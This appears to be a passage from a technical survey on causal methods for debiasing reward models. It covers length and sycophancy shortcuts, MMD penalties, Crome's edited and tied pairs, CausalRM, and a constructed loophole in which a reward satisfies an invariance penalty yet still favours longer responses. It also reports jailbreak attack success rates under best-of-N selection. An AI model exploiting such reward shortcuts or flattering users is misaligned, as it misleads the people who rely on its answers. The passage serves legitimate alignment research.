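Training a reward model minimises −log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected)). In the earlier notation, the input X is a prompt and a response, the label Y is whether that response was chosen, and the reward r is the predictor f.

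### Which causal structure preference data have

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) draw a causal graph in which a prompt and two responses determine an annotator's unobserved rewards, and those rewards determine the label. Predicting preferences is therefore a causal-direction problem. The editing test that Castro and colleagues proposed for medical images leads to the same conclusion, because an annotator who had seen an edited response might have chosen differently.

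Other preference data have the opposite causal direction. A developer may ask for one good response and one deliberately flawed one, much as SNLI annotators wrote hypotheses to match a given label. The label then comes before the text, so the problem is anticausal. The reward-model papers discussed here do not draw this distinction, so the conditions below are an application of the earlier theory, not published results.

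The prompt is usually a common cause of the spurious factor and the invariant part of the input. A request for an essay leads to longer responses than a request for a date, and to different content. An invariant reward may therefore vary with length across prompts, so the analyst has to condition on the prompt. The language model that wrote the response can be another common cause. The causal graph in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) includes unobserved traits of the writer that affect both quality and style. If a stronger model writes better and longer responses, quality and length are correlated even among responses to the same prompt.

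| How the pairs arose | Condition that an invariant reward satisfies |
|---|---|
| Annotators compare finished responses | r ⊥ Z given the prompt |
| Writers produce good and bad responses to order | r ⊥ Z given the prompt and the label |
| Someone adds Z to finished responses according to their label | r ⊥ Z given the prompt and the label |
| A scorer that favours Z picks the best of several responses | neither condition follows |

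The table assumes that the prompt is the only common cause of Z and the invariant part. The last row describes a common way to build preference data, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses. If the scorer favours length, a short response must be unusually good to win, so quality and length become dependent among the winners.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe another problem, which a penalty cannot solve. When users write their own prompts and then judge the responses, a trait of the user can affect both the prompts and the judgments. For example, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive responses full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model may then learn to reward jargon, although other readers would dislike it. Recording the user's expertise or assigning prompts at random addresses this problem.

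### A marginal penalty and its conditional variant

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' approach to reward models. In its graph, the response affects the label through its true quality, and Z also affects the label directly because annotators are biased. As in the reoffending example, errors in the label depend on Z, so an invariant reward satisfies r ⊥ Z. At this step the paper refers to the part unconnected to the label, but the argument needs the invariant part, which is the part Z does not affect. The graph has no common cause of Z and the invariant part, so it leaves out the effect of the prompt.

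To enforce the condition, they add an MMD penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. Length takes too many values to compare one by one, so they sort responses into 10, 20 or 30 bins and sum the MMD between every pair of bins. They also test a conditional variant, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. They don't derive this variant from the graph, but use it for the practical reason that developers mostly care about generating responses like the chosen ones.

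In all their experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, first as a reward model and then as a language model trained on the reward model's rewards. To study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, they built 1,727 examples in which the user suggests an answer but expresses doubt. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80 percent of the chosen responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

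| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

The measure is lenient because it counts a prompt only if all 50 of its responses contain the phrase. The user's suggestion is also always correct in these prompts, so the experiment shows that the penalties can discourage a stock phrase but does not test whether they make a model contradict a mistaken user.

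To test their penalties on length bias, Wang and colleagues used the Alpaca preference data to compare 60 models trained with the penalties against 56 trained with an ordinary reward model, most of which had an explicit length penalty. Both variants of their method produced better responses, as measured by win rate against the starting model.

For the discrimination experiment, they selected 35,567 examples that mention demographic groups from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between assistant responses. They then tested the language models on decisions such as who should receive a kidney transplant. The average effect of age, race and gender was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. Most of the improvement came from prompts that signalled race and gender only through a name. When the prompt stated them outright,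 both variants scored 0.009, slightly worse than the model's 0.007 before reinforcement learning.

The remaining experiments turned sentiment classification into preference data. Each prompt contained a review, the chosen response was its correct label, and the rejected response was the wrong one. The spurious factor was a concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, which the researchers linked to every positive review in training. The table averages over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept. Bias is how strongly the concept sways the model's answer, and zero is best.

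| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Marginal | Conditional | Bias: ordinary | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

On IMDB, the conditional variant had the lowest bias but was not much more accurate than guessing. Its low bias is partly trivial, because a model that guesses does not respond to concepts.

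### Whether the data explain which variant won

Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between the variants to future work, but the way they built each dataset suggests an explanation.

In the sycophancy data, the phrase was added according to the label, so the label affects Z and the conditional penalty is the right one. An ideal reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, averages 0.8 among responses with the phrase and 0.2 among those without it, so the marginal penalty pushes the model away from this ideal. The conditional penalty is zero because the ideal reward is always 1 among chosen responses and always 0 among rejected ones, with or without the phrase. As this predicts, the conditional variant performed best by a wide margin.

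In the discrimination data, people judged finished responses, which favours the marginal penalty, and that variant performed better. Sample size may also be a simpler explanation, because the 60 demographic groups make 1,770 pairs to compare and the conditional variant has only half as many examples for each comparison.

The concept data are different because each review appears twice, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. The ideal reward satisfies both conditions, so neither penalty excludes it. But the marginal penalty cannot detect the shortcut that the researchers planted. For example, another exclusive-or predictor could give 1 to "positive" when a review mentions food, 1 to "negative" when it does not, and 0 otherwise. Every review would then contribute one reward of 1 and one of 0, whether or not it mentions food. The conditional penalty does detect this shortcut,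 because it compares rewards for chosen responses separately. All training reviews that don't mention food are negative, so their chosen responses always score 1, whereas the chosen response to a negative review that mentions food scores 0.

This fits the Amazon results, where the marginal penalty left accuracy almost unchanged and the conditional one raised it by 15 points. It does not explain why the marginal penalty helped so much on Yelp and IMDB, or why the conditional one failed on IMDB. That failure may be due to the conditional penalty's weight, which the researchers set to 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two datasets. Too large a weight can push a model towards constant predictions. No experiment changed how the data arose while keeping everything else the same, so the causal explanation remains a plausible account after the fact.

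### The constant that preferences leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, so adding any number c(p) to all the rewards for prompt p doesn't change the predicted preferences. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* describes the reward as fixed up to an additive constant, but as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the constant can differ between prompts because each comparison involves only one prompt. In principle, c(p) doesn't affect reinforcement learning either, because it adds the same amount whatever the language model writes.

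A penalty on raw rewards does depend on c(p), and a model can exploit this. Suppose the length of a response is Z = T + N, where T is the typical length for its prompt and N is how far this response departs from it. Let T and N be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now consider the reward

r = Z − 2T = N − T.

The covariance of r with length is Var(N) − Var(T) = 0. Since both variables are normal, r is independent of Z, and the marginal penalty is zero for any kernel and any weight. But T is the same for two responses to one prompt, so the difference between their rewards equals the difference between their lengths. The longer response therefore always gets the higher reward, and a language model trained on this reward model would learn to write long responses.

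Ordinary training does not discourage this solution. Changing c(p) leaves the preference loss unchanged, while removing the length bias increases the loss if annotators favoured long responses. The conditional variant also compares raw rewards across prompts, so c(p) can distort it too.

Wang and colleagues' models did not rely only on this loophole. The researchers ranked 50 responses to each prompt by reward and computed the average length at each rank. Models with a larger penalty weight ranked shorter responses higher. Since c(p) cannot change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, the penalty must have changed how the models treat length.

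The theory suggests a safer target, the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. An invariant model's reward difference should be uncorrelated with the length difference if annotators judged finished text, the prompt is the only common cause of length and quality, and the two responses are in random order. In the example above, the correlation is 1. If the label affects Z, as in the sycophancy data, the analyst should instead check whether the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's depends on which response has the phrase.

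Another option is to collect information that fixes the constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplements the comparisons with two anchors, which are judgements about individual responses. It models each response as having an average reward and a spread, and proves that the two anchors determine both. Rewards for different prompts then share a scale, so a model can no longer shift them freely to satisfy a penalty.

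### Edits to quality, and pairs that should tie

A penalty also requires someone to name and record each spurious factor. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by naming the qualities that should count instead. Their method, Crome, combines edits that change which response is better with pairs that should receive equal rewards:

1. A language model reads a question with two answers and lists five attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy and completeness.
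2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time, and the chosen answer to worsen one at a time. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version is the chosen one.
3. The method takes two answers to one question and places them under an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair is a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, and trains on them together with the original data.

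For a tied pair whose rewards differ by Δ, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]. (The paper's combined formula has an extra minus sign, which would push the rewards apart.) Near Δ = 0, the loss is about log 2 + Δ²/8, so it works like the squared penalty on spurious-factor pairs. Both answers share a prompt, so c(p) cancels and the loophole above does not arise.

Srivastava and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 preference pairs, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits. The table shows the share of pairs that reward models based on Gemma-2-9B ranked correctly. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and reWordBench repeats its tests after changes that should not matter, such as paraphrases or added punctuation. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions.

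| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome did no better on familiar data, so its gains elsewhere probably come from relying on different features. A version that takes both answers as input at once gained more, reaching 87.8 percent on RewardBench and 72.7 percent on reWordBench. Part of the benefit depends on which model generates the edits. When the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, that version's reWordBench score fell to 67.9 percent, still above RRM's 64.7.

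Selecting responses by reward is a harder test because it favors responses that the reward model mistakenly rates highly. The researchers sampled several responses to each harmful prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With 2 samples, attacks succeeded 32.2 percent of the time with Crome and 32.8 percent with the ordinary model. With 32 samples, the rates were 39.4 and 42.1 percent. Attacks succeeded more often with more samples under both models, but the increase was smaller with Crome.

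A reward model can tie every pair of answers to an unrelated question and still reward length on relevant ones. Suppose the reward is relevance × (quality + length). Relevance is zero under an unrelated question, so every such pair ties, but length still counts in full whenever an answer is relevant. The researchers also tried rewriting the rejected answer to match the quality of the chosen one while keeping the rejected answer's style, and labelling that pair a tie. This tests style on a relevant question, and it gave the best results on reWordBench. They preferred the unrelated questions because the rewrites did not match quality exactly and unrelated questions did better on RewardBench.

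Srivastava and colleagues prove that edits to quality can recover the true reward in an idealised model, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that:

- every attribute is either present or absent;
- the true reward depends on a few quality attributes and pairs of them;
- each edit changes exactly one quality attribute;
- no spurious attribute changes as a result.

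The last assumption conflicts with the paper's account of real edits, in which making an answer clearer may also change its length. The tied pairs are meant to handle such side effects, but the proof does not cover them.

For the learned reward to be the intended one, the list of attributes must also include everything that should count and nothing else. This is the coverage requirement for label-flipping edits. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the language model lists format as an attribute worth 15 percent of the total. That is reasonable for this request, but elsewhere the paper gives formatting as a typical spurious attribute. The method therefore still relies on the language model that writes the list to decide what is spurious.

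### Splitting the model's representation

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, requires neither a list of spurious factors nor edited responses. It takes the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response and splits it into a causal part with 128 dimensions and a non-causal part with 512. Training combines four objectives:

- The reward depends on the causal part alone and must predict preferences.
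- An information penalty discourages both parts from storing more than they need.
- The two parts together must allow a decoder to reconstruct the original representation.
- An adversary tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make it fail.

The researchers compared CausalRM with the MMD penalty and with ODIN, a method that gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and a known spurious factor. On mathematics, these two methods treated length as the spurious factor. On dialogue, it was an opening phrase that the researchers had added to 80 percent of chosen responses and 20 percent of rejected ones, but the phrase was equally common in both in the dialogue tests. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly.

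| Method | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, new datasets | Dialogue, familiar | Dialogue, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The phrase lowered the ordinary reward model's performance on familiar dialogue by 11.4 points compared with training on clean data, but lowered CausalRM's by only 1.7. Language models also did better when trained on CausalRM's rewards. On familiar mathematics problems, 74.0 percent of final answers were correct with CausalRM and 67.8 percent with the ordinary reward model.

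Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average reward hardly varies with the length of a solution. That comparison pools chosen solutions to different problems, so it mixes the effect of length with the arbitrary constant in each prompt's reward. A more convincing test changed only a solution's final answer. When the change made a correct answer wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1 percent of cases and the ordinary model's in 65.0 percent. Correcting a wrong answer gave similar figures. CausalRM was therefore more sensitive to correctness, which should affect the reward, though in about one case in seven its reward still moved in the wrong direction or did not change.

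It is less clear why the split should separate quality from spurious features, since none of the four objectives distinguishes a feature that causes preferences from one that merely predicts them. Suppose length predicts preferences in the training data. The adversary pushes length out of the non-causal part, because that part must not predict preferences. The decoder still needs length to be stored somewhere, so it is pushed into the causal part, where the reward can use it. The information penalty works against this, but it also discourages storing genuine qualities.

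The assumptions of the paper's identifiability theorem supply the missing distinction. The theorem requires several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and differ enough to expose any dependence on them. It also requires the learned causal part to have the same distribution in every environment and to keep all the information about the reward. Under these conditions, the learned part matches the true one up to a reversible transformation. But the training objective includes no environments and no term that compares them. To get the theorem's guarantee, an analyst would have to collect such data, for instance from annotators or writers with different stylistic habits, and add a penalty for differences between environments.

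### Correcting one bias among several

Reward models usually rely on several spurious features. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for one of them can shift optimisation pressure to the others, if the features are correlated and each carries some signal about quality. For example, if long responses also tend to contain more lists and agree more with the user, a model that can no longer reward length may reward those features instead. Someone who audited only length would then conclude that the correction had worked.

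Corrections can also remove something that people want. The same paper cites Bu and colleagues, who tested two ways of reducing length bias, balancing the data and giving length its own output. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. This happens because the best length depends on the task. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, and a reward that is invariant to length cannot reflect this difference. The analyst may want to rule out only a preference for more length than the task needs, which requires a narrower definition of Z.

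Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, try to correct several biases together without changing the trained reward model's weights. They find neurons whose activity correlates strongly with biases specified in advance, and suppress them when the model scores a response. Editing fewer than 2 percent of the neurons made the models less sensitive to several kinds of spurious feature without lowering their benchmark performance. Language models trained on preference labels from the corrected 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter reward models performed about as well as ones trained with a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. The method assumes that the suppressed neurons carry the bias and little else. Correlation alone cannot establish that, because a neuron that tracks length may also track detail.

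*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on debiasing reward models, cites work by Moya, Semendinger, Lin and Thornley that proposes training on tied pairs ("tie training") to counter spurious correlations in preference optimisation. Ties suit this problem because they constrain the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. This difference is all that preference data determine and all that affects the language model's training. Someone still has to decide which responses should be tied.
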